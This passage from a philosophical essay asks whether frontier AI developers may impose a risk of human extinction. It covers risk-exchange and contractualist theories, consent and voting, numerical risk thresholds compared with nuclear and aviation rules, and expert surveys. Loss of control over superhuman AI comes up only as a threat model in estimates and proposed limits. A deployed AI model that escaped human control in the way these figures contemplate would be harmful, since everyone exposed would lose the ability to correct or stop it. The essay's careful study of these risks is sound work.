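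The opposite rule would permit a risk only if the exposed person gains more from it than she loses. This would again forbid ordinary activities such as driving, because a stranger's car trip puts her at risk and does nothing for her. But if everyone is allowed to drive, she can drive too, and they may all be better off. Hansson then extends this exchange of risks to risks of different kinds. One person lives near a factory whose product she doesn't use, and uses the product of a factory that pollutes somebody else's town. Each person bears the risk from one factory and benefits from the other factory.

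Even this rule permits too much. Suppose the members of a lower class do all the dangerous work and are only slightly better off than they would be outside society, while an upper class lives in safety. Everyone benefits from this system, but it is plainly unjust. Hansson's final rule therefore permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits them. Those who impose a risk must then justify exposing that particular person to it, whereas in ordinary risk analysis they justify accepting the risk as such, whoever bears it.

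Frontier AI fits this rule surprisingly well in some respects and badly in others. The risk of extinction falls equally on everyone, including the executives who decide to take it. But the benefits are much less equal. Shareholders may become enormously rich, while a subsistence farmer may get little more than somewhat better medical advice. There is also not much of a system for controlling the risks. Drivers need licences and insurance and must obey speed limits they did not set, whereas AI companies largely judge for themselves, under the Seoul commitments, whether their remaining risks are acceptable.

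The rule also leaves open what "advantage" means. A farmer might be better off with risky AI than with no AI, but worse off than if developers took another ten years to make it safer. Few young and healthy people would gain from skipping that delay, though someone with a fatal illness might. Hansson describes his rule as preliminary and says it needs further specification. Anyone applying it to AI would have to specify, among other things, which alternative to compare against.

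### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a version of contractualism that makes this demand for individual justification the basis of morality. In his view, an act is wrong if nobody could defend it by principles that everyone affected would have to accept as reasonable. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death.

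When an act is risky, a contractualist has to decide which complaints to compare. Ex ante contractualists compare complaints based on each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, while ex post contractualists compare the complaints people would have once the outcome is known.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed limb. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If all the children get the second vaccine, about 1,000 will die. But a parent who cared only about her own child could reasonably choose it, and Frick argues that the doctors can therefore justify it to every child.

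The result changes if the doctors know who will die. Suppose a third vaccine would protect 999,000 children completely and fail to protect 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by their genes. Those 1,000 have an overwhelming complaint beforehand, so the doctors must choose the first vaccine. Critics find it odd that knowing who will die matters so much when the number of deaths is the same.

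Frick also tries to rule out a government holding a lottery and using the losers in lethal medical experiments. If the experiments saved enough lives, the plan would improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick answers that people must be able to justify each stage of a plan when they carry it out, and the losers are known by the time the experiments begin. Similarly, an AI developer's justification that was sound before training may no longer be sound at release if tests have shown the system to be more dangerous than expected.

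*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should judge by outcomes, because the ex ante view still has consequences they could not accept. On the ex post view, a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed limb, so the first vaccine is the right choice. But almost every large and useful activity eventually kills somebody, so the ex post view threatens to forbid them all. Endörfer thinks a general ban is implausible and would mean giving up a great deal, and that compensation for victims is likely to be an important part of any compromise.

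### Eight thousand deaths, or everyone's

Two hypothetical products each impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on eight billion people. One is a drug with a fatal side effect that strikes people independently. The expected number of deaths is 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. The other is an AI system that will kill either everybody or nobody. The chance that nobody dies is 999,999 in a million, but the expected number of deaths is still 8,000.

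Häggström does this second calculation for GPT-5 and thinks 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he declines to call the release forbidden on that ground alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Hansson gives a reason for treating the two products differently. Averages are a good guide to seat-belt laws because there are so many accidents that chance evens out, and a law expected to prevent 100 deaths a year will prevent roughly that many. Chance can't even out in this way for human extinction, which can happen only once.

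McCarthy's theory treats the two products alike if it is applied to one person at a time. Each person bears a burden equal to that of a single Sunday drive, which a modest benefit would justify. Adding up everyone's burdens also gives the same total for both products. Ex ante contractualism also treats them alike, because each person's prospects are the same whether or not everyone else would die too.

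Hansson's rule can separate the drug from the AI system. A society that sells the drug can compensate the victims' families, withdraw the drug and tax the company that profited, so it can keep the exchange of risks fair. If the AI system kills everyone, nobody is left to do these things. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* similarly proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm greater than people could realistically repair. A principle about repair should be stricter still about extinction. But the principle must apply to the harm done to society as a whole, since the deaths of the drug's 8,000 victims can't be repaired either.

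The ex post view gives the strangest result. The drug is practically certain to kill some people, and each of them would have a complaint strong enough to rule out any product that only offered convenience. The AI system will almost certainly have no victims. If contractualists discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, the risk of extinction is about a million times easier to justify than the drug. If they don't discount, they must forbid the AI system and every other activity that has any chance of killing anyone.

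Few people would accept that a shared risk is so much better than separate ones. The problem is that comparing complaints one at a time makes the complaint against eight billion deaths no stronger than the complaint against one. People who never exist have no complaint at all. Contractualists can fairly reply that their theory covers only what people owe to each other, and that there are other reasons to care about humanity's survival. But this means contractualism alone cannot explain why extinction is especially bad.

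The disagreement matters less at higher risks. Häggström puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages. If he is right, each person's chance of dying is at least 100,000 times what it is on the Sunday drive. A developer would then owe each of them a very large benefit on any of these views, and would have to show there was no safer way to provide it.

### Asking for permission

Consent would make much of this weighing unnecessary. Doctors may perform operations with a substantial risk of death if the patient understands the danger and agrees. Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, but surgeons get such patients' consent before operating.

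Asking everyone for consent is much harder. Häggström reports a dilemma from a 2006 paper by Hansson. If everyone affected can say no, a single refusal stops a project, and large projects become impossible. If people can't say no, Hansson thinks it wrong to call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Pak-Hang Wong discussed the problem for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, in 2016. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI, since both could affect practically everyone on the planet.

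A veto that applied only to projects that might kill everyone would still let people build railways and develop drugs. But it would also let one person stop the world from deflecting an asteroid if the attempt had a small chance of making the impact worse, even when doing nothing was more dangerous.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it. He thought that, knowing nothing about their chances, they would choose the society in which the worst position is as good as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts this with the view of the economist John Harsanyi, in which people assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the society with the highest expected value. Someone who applied Rawls's reasoning to AI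 would probably reject any real chance of extinction, while Harsanyi's reasoning might justify accepting one for a large enough gain.

Hansson objects that no single rule for decisions under risk would be adopted by all participants. If they all agree because they use the same rule, the rule justifies the outcome and the imagined agreement adds nothing. This is a serious problem for hypothetical consent to AI, because much of people's disagreement is over attitudes to risk. Having participants choose without knowing their own position would still stop a dying billionaire, for example, from choosing a rule that favors people like him. But everyone faces the same risk of extinction whatever their position, so this ignorance does little to settle how much of that risk is acceptable.

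### Consent by vote

Häggström concludes that individual informed consent is unsuited to the problem, but argues that the companies still need democratically legitimate collective consent. He argues they would need it even if extinction were impossible, because their plans would transform the labour market and the rest of society. He thinks this consent requires elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he sees neither condition being met at present.

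An election in one country would not be enough. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave 96% of the people at risk without a say. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a milder form of the same weakness. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. The plan is to add other countries with significant power over AI development, but to keep the council small so that it can act quickly. It is difficult to decide quickly in an emergency and also give everyone a part in the decision.

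Democracies often bind dissenters. People who vote against a tax must still pay it, which seems fair partly because they had a vote and can try to repeal the tax later. Constitutions also protect some things from majorities, usually including the lives of the minority. Accepting a high risk of extinction would endanger those lives and might remove the chance to reverse the decision. The best case for binding dissenters would be that every available choice, including delay, puts lives at risk, so somebody has to decide. Even then, a majority should have to meet a higher standard to accept a high risk of extinction than to raise taxes.

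More than two billion people are children. Parents can consent to medical treatment for them only when it is in the child's own interest, and a court may step in if it is not. A parent could accept a risky operation for a dying child, but not the same risk to a healthy child in return for a higher family income. Since most children have decades ahead of them, anyone consenting to a dangerous AI system on their behalf would need to show that it was good for them, regardless of its benefits to old or ill adults.

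Later generations cannot agree to anything yet. If humanity dies out, they will never exist, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong people who never exist. Häggström regards considering their possible lives as an impractical detour when AI threatens people who are already alive. But humanity might survive and permanently lose control of its future. Later generations would then live under conditions that people today chose and they could not change. No vote today could count as their permission, so the most today's voters can do is try to leave them the power to decide for themselves.

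### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which the treaty proposal cites. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

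Requiring both conditions is sensible, because public support does not make a system safe, and scientists who may be able to establish its safety have no authority to accept a danger on behalf of everyone else. The public may have that authority, although the statement does not specify which public it means or how much support would count as strong. The signatures show only that tens of thousands of people from opposite political camps wanted development to stop until both conditions were met, and people who sign petitions are not a representative sample of the public.

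Polls do better on that point. The institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. But the 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and it is easy to ask for proof when the question mentions no drawbacks.

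In the spring of 2025, Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, to survey more than 3,000 American adults. Given a choice, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The two surveys' sponsors have very different aims, so neither result is likely to simply reflect its sponsor's wishes. However, neither question covered what chance of extinction people would accept in return for which benefits, and opinions may have changed since 2025.

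Using today's chatbot does not mean agreeing to the risks of a more powerful successor, though a developer might argue that people show their real preferences by using its products. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but people who have never used one are in equal danger. The philosopher David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He said this was like claiming that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea.

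Polls can therefore count against a developer more easily than they can help it. If most respondents oppose a project, the developer cannot plausibly claim that the public has accepted its risks. Majority support would only be an opinion, given by people without authority to decide for anyone else, and probably after a few minutes' thought. The project would still put those who disagreed at risk against their will, and nobody would have asked the rest of the world.

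## Set the level at which a risk is too great

According to step 3, there is a level of risk above which a maker must not build. To test this, suppose for now that everyone knows the probabilities, and that a developer's next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone, which no safeguard will lower. Duty-based ethics offers little help here, because its rules mostly concern kinds of act, such as killing or breaking a promise, and it isn't obvious whether taking a 1% risk of killing everyone counts as one of them.

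### From "do not kill" to a number

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers prohibitions that no amount of good can override. One example is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If a court must acquit whenever there is any chance of innocence, it can never convict, because nobody's guilt is completely certain. If it must acquit only when it is certain of innocence, it can convict almost anyone.

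A rule against killing has the same problem. It leads to paralysis if it forbids every action that might kill someone, but if it forbids only actions that are certain to kill, it would allow a company to release a system that was 99% likely to kill everyone.

One solution, as with the right against risk, is to set a threshold of risk below which good results may justify the act. Tarsney raises the objection, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, that it is hard to see why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be fine and a 28% chance strictly forbidden.

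He derives a threshold from a very weak principle of rationality. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. On an absolutist view, keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the chance that you promised is 50% or more, then for any level of goodness, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, and for some levels it is more likely, so you have no reason to prefer the game. At 49% this argument fails, because the game is now slightly more likely to give you a really good afternoon.

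So the 50% threshold isn't arbitrary, but it is very lax. In its simple form, Tarsney's rule would forbid a dangerous AI system only if catastrophe was at least as likely as not. Tarsney admits that a judge could hardly be comfortable with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and he leaves room for stricter rules on other grounds. He also argues that the threshold can fall close to zero when people are very uncertain how good their options are.

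### Weights instead of a line

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar uses no threshold. He assigns a weight to every reason for or against an act, multiplies it by the probability that the reason applies, and compares the totals. A consequentialist calculates in much the same way, but Lazar's weights can reflect duties, so killing someone can count for much more than failing to save someone.

In the earlier example, a system would either save 200 million people or kill all eight billion. If killing a person counts the same as failing to save one, releasing the system is wrong when the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 2.4%. The limit falls to about 0.25% if killing counts ten times as much, and to about 0.025% if it counts a hundred times as much. A weighted duty therefore does set a limit on risk, but that limit rises with the size of the benefit.

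Lazar also allows people to do less than the best when the best would require too great a sacrifice, but this gives them little freedom to harm others. He thinks a father may save his own son instead of ten strangers, but may not divert a runaway trolley onto two people to save him. If a father may not kill two people to save his child, a company can hardly justify endangering people by appealing to the revenue it would lose.

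Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects that deontologists have no good reason to multiply. Multiplying makes sense for an investor who wants to maximize money, but someone who obeys a duty isn't trying to maximize anything. In his example, a man could shorten a journey by driving his truck across farmland where he wouldn't see children playing. This is wrong when children are often there, even if he is carrying food to a famine. During the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the fields, he may be required to take the shortcut. Tenenbaum agrees that the likelihood matters, but he thinks this is because it changes what kind of act the driver performs.

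Tenenbaum describes well what seems wrong with releasing a very dangerous system. But the developer still has to know how likely a catastrophe must be before a release is wrong in that way, so his view still requires setting a level of risk.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) combines weights with a cut-off. Barrington multiplies the seriousness of a breach by its probability and then rounds the result. The risk of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the value of the trip can justify it. The same small probability of killing billions of people doesn't round to zero. Barrington proposes this rule for AI systems, but their developers could use it too. The rule avoids a serious fault of thresholds based only on probability, under which a one-in-a-million chance of one death counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

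### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raised an objection that applies to any threshold. In its example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. He ought to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims but must never kill an innocent person, and he can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. Suppose he must not shoot a skier whose chance of being innocent is above a threshold of 10%. Each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent.

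1. The first skier's chance of being innocent is below the threshold, so the sniper ought to shoot him.
2. The second skier's chance is also below it, so the sniper ought to shoot him too.
3. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%.
4. This is above the threshold, so the sniper must not shoot both.

He ought to do each of two things, and he must not do both.

Tarsney replies that deontologists should judge each choice on its own. The sniper has two choices, each within the threshold, and "shooting both" is not a third choice with a probability of its own. This holds even if he hits both skiers with one bullet, because he could have spared either. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he has a single choice with a 17% chance of killing an innocent person, so he must let twenty people die. Tarsney accepts this result, though he finds it extremely counterintuitive.

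A different reply applies the threshold to each person's risk separately. Tarsney lists Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch among the philosophers who have defended thresholds against the objection. On the individualist version of that defence, each skier is entitled to object to a 9% chance that the sniper kills him while he is innocent, but not to the other skier's 9%, so the two risks are never added together.

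Huemer raises two problems for personal thresholds. The first is that they ignore how many people are in danger. With a limit of 10%, a soldier would not be allowed to end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. But he would be allowed to end it by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with its million inhabitants, because each person in the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. The second problem is that risks do add up when two acts endanger the same person. Huemer considers that situation less common, and he is right about courts and snipers. But it is the normal situation for extinction, because every release endangers the same eight billion people, so the individualist reply does not help AI developers as it helps snipers.

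The sniper could also keep a running total of the risk he takes, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of his allowance. Huemer thinks the same rule would force courts to shut down. Suppose courts may accept at most a 1% chance of ever punishing an innocent person, and each conviction has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. They would reach the limit after about a thousand convictions, and after a million they would almost certainly have punished someone innocent. This is a strong objection to a running total for criminal trials, because a society needs a great many convictions and can release and compensate people it wrongly convicts. The objection is much weaker for extinction, because companies release dozens of frontier models rather than millions, and nobody could reverse extinction or compensate its victims.

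A weighted duty avoids the contradiction, because if each shot is worth its risk, so are both. But it sets no ceiling on the total risk. Suppose killing counts no more than failing to save. A developer whose system would save 200 million people should then accept a 2% chance of killing everyone, since that is below the 2.4% limit, and should accept it again with the next model if it offers the same odds. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) explores the shortcomings of simple expected value when someone faces a risky choice repeatedly, and Lazar has since written that moral philosophy needs a theory of choices made over time. Until there is one, the safest course for a developer is to weigh each release and also keep the total risk below a ceiling.

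### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He said his own might be as high as 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason was that AI might save people from the many other things that threaten humanity.

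Häggström won't state his own figure, but he warns against applying anyone's Faust parameter to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, the same reasoning makes it acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, catastrophe becomes slightly more likely than not after 35 releases, because the chance of surviving them all is 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

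The calculation depends on the releases being independent. If instead there is a 2% chance that everyone's safety methods share a fatal flaw, which would cause a catastrophe at the first release or never, the total risk for all 35 releases is only 2%. At the other extreme, if each release had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and at most one could cause it, the total would be 70%. A developer therefore has to estimate how likely the next model is to cause a catastrophe given that the earlier ones didn't. The lack of a catastrophe so far is some evidence of safety, but a new model is usually more capable than earlier ones, so it may bring dangers that they could not.

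Companies can also divide the danger by cause. Lazar imagines a firefighter who may ignore anything with a probability below 1%. The firefighter can divide "the wind changes" into many exact speeds and directions, each below 1%, and ignore them all. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) makes the same objection to any rule that ignores small probabilities. With a limit of 1% for each kind of danger, an AI company could approve a model that had a 0.9% chance of causing extinction in each of three ways: through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. If these are independent, the total chance of extinction is about 2.7%.

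If the limit applies to each release, a company can also evade it by calling a major new model an update. A ceiling on the total risk from all frontier development over a stated period is harder to evade. It should cover models that companies use only internally, since some of the risk begins before release.

### Sharing the allowance

If five companies each allow themselves a total risk of 2%, the people at risk face almost 10%. Huemer uses juries to show why it is awkward to decide whose risks count. If a jury must count the risks that all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial until nobody can be convicted. If each juror counts only the risks he has taken, members of the same jury may need different standards, depending on which trials they have served on before.

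For AI, counting only a company's own risks is clearly the worse choice, because a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. But if everyone's risks count, a careful company may have to stop because a reckless one has used up the allowance. That is unfair to the careful company, but the limit exists to protect the public. US radiation rules for workers follow the same principle. An employer must subtract any dose a worker has received in other jobs that year from the amount the worker may still receive, even if the new employer has never exposed anyone to radiation.

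A public authority would have to divide the allowance among companies, because the companies themselves have a stake in the result. Equal shares would reward anyone who founded a new company, and shares based on past releases would reward whichever company had already taken the most risk. If there is no such authority, a company can still estimate how much risk the others have imposed and subtract that from the allowance.

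### What other industries allow

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have long used numerical risk thresholds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals for power plants in 1986 and later adopted a separate benchmark for accidents that damage a reactor's core. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its figure for aircraft systems in Advisory Circular 25.1309, and European guidance uses the same figure. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs hundreds of dams, issued its guidelines on public protection in 2011. Some of these figures are goals or reasons to act rather than strict legal limits.

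| Source | What it covers | Highest figure | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC safety goals | Prompt death of an average nearby resident in a nuclear accident | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million | year |
| NRC benchmark | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | reactor per year |
| FAA | One kind of catastrophic system failure in an airliner | about 1 in a billion | flight hour |
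| Bureau of Reclamation | Failure of a dam | 1 in 10,000 | dam per year |
| Bureau of Reclamation | Expected deaths from dam failure | 0.001 | dam per year |

Regulators derived the aviation figure by dividing a total allowed risk among possible failures. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one catastrophe from system failures in ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could cause a catastrophe, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. They admitted that the hundred was arbitrary, but because they had set the total first, a manufacturer could not gain much by naming more kinds of failure.

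None of these figures directly shows what risk of extinction is acceptable. The two dam guidelines, both used by the same agency, agree for a dam whose failure would kill ten people, because a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of ten deaths is 0.001 expected deaths a year. For extinction, they differ by a factor of 800 million. A 1-in-10,000 annual risk of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction per century. Keeping expected deaths to 0.001 a year would require an annual probability no higher than one in eight trillion.

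Limits on deaths per year also assume that society will survive an accident and can correct what caused it, which would not be true of extinction. At the NRC's benchmark, a fleet of 400 reactors would have one core-damage accident about every 25 years. A country might accept that because a containment building may hold the radiation, people can leave the area, and engineers can correct the fault in other plants.

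Some also question whether such figures belong in ethics at all. Burri (2022) argues that principles of permissible risk should not refer to quantified individual risks, partly because the available estimates will often not fit a particular person's situation. The NRC's "average" resident, for example, may not match any actual resident. This problem matters less for extinction, because everyone would die together, so individual differences hardly affect the risk.

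### Numbers for frontier AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. That limit, which he compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors, is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, but losing control of superhuman AI would be far worse than damaging a reactor. At Russell's rate, the risk would take about two million years to add up to Aaronson's 2%.

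Earlier in 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control. They called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who was said to have set a limit before the Trinity test of about three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Outsiders could then compare a company's estimate with a limit, but someone would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

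Lawmakers have been more willing to define the harm than the probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable a "material" risk is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has companies define their own criteria for acceptable risk, chiefly in terms of what a model can do. A capability is easier to test than a probability of extinction, but whoever sets a rule such as "stop if the model can help a novice make a biological weapon" still has to judge how likely an attack would then be and whether that likelihood is acceptable.

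The enormous gap between Aaronson's limit and Russell's matters only if the actual risk lies between them. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. That is at least five times Aaronson's limit, which is the highest limit for extinction risk that anyone in this discussion has defended. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate and reads it as a risk of extinction can conclude that the total risk is too high without knowing exactly where the limit is, but someone who puts the total risk at one in 10,000 has to decide between Aaronson's limit and Russell's.

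### Fix the line before the estimate

Developers can misuse even a sensible limit by choosing it after they have seen the estimate. Suppose a company estimates a 0.5% risk for its new model and announces that it accepts anything below 1%. It then estimates a 1.5% risk for the next model and says that 2% is reasonable given the benefits. Each decision follows the limit in force at the time, but the limit has never stopped a release. Weighted duties are especially open to this misuse, because a company can justify a higher limit just by finding a larger benefit.

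There can be good reasons to change a limit. If a new disease starts killing millions of people and the system would probably help cure it, a higher risk may be justified. The disease would be a reason to raise the limit whatever the risk estimate turned out to be, but a disappointing test result is not a reason to raise it. Before testing, a company should therefore write down the limit, the harms and period it covers, and how much of the allowed risk earlier models have already used. Someone who doesn't profit from the release should have to approve any later increase.

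## Judge the risk when its probability is unknown

A limit on risk is useful only if people can tell whether a system exceeds it. Step 4 is the hardest of the five premises to judge because nobody knows the probability that the next frontier model will cause a catastrophe. The premise holds if the system's risk is above the limit, or if nobody can show that it is below. Many people have published estimates of the probability, and both critics and developers usually start from them.

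### Surveys, panels and laboratory staff

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For the latest survey, in December 2024, the group invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at frontier AI companies were probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at those venues.

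The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts, conducted in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimate was 0.08% if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and 1% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

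For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. The table shows their figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

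| Who answered | Event | Period | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | none stated | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | by 2100 | 10% (median) |
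| Delphi experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Some current and former employees of AI laboratories give higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither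 regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. They cover different events, since a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction, and several depend on a condition that may not come true. They also concern AI development as a whole, whereas step 4 is about one system. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Hubinger as saying in the same discussion that "the risk from present models is low", which is consistent with his 10%. Anyone who cites a survey against the release of a particular model still has to estimate how much that model adds to the total risk.

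### What a figure of 10% means

Regulators could base their limits for airliners on past accidents, but there is no such record for extinction caused by AI, so every figure in the table is a judgement. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside a laboratory such a figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty".

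The wording of a question can greatly change the answers, a well-documented weakness of expert surveys according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like almost the same event, the date was 2098.

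Survey estimates also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before it began, they gave a mean probability of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, while the researchers' mean in 2023 was 16.2%. Surveys of researchers could have a similar selection bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics do the same, the respondents will be more worried than the profession as a whole.

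In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader gives good reasons to think this effect is small. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered the first question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. So worried activists did not produce the result, but the estimate may still be inaccurate, because people who have barely thought about a subject are not much of an authority on it.

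*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models to estimate this risk. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than those of human experts. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the models learned from text in which people discuss exactly these numbers.

AI Impacts claims only that its survey disproves something people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That would have been reassuring if true, so the finding is a good reason to investigate the danger. But the survey's numbers are too uncertain to establish the first half of step 4, that a given system is above the limit, or to let a developer show that its system is below it.

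### The case that the danger is too speculative

Sceptics think that a danger supported by so little evidence cannot create a duty. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can forecast the odds from empirical evidence. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict that AI will kill everyone. He conceded that AI has no equivalent of the statistics on asteroid strikes or the precise models that physicists can use to rule out a disaster. Jecker and colleagues also see a conflict of interest when technology executives lead the debate on ethics, and they fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms.

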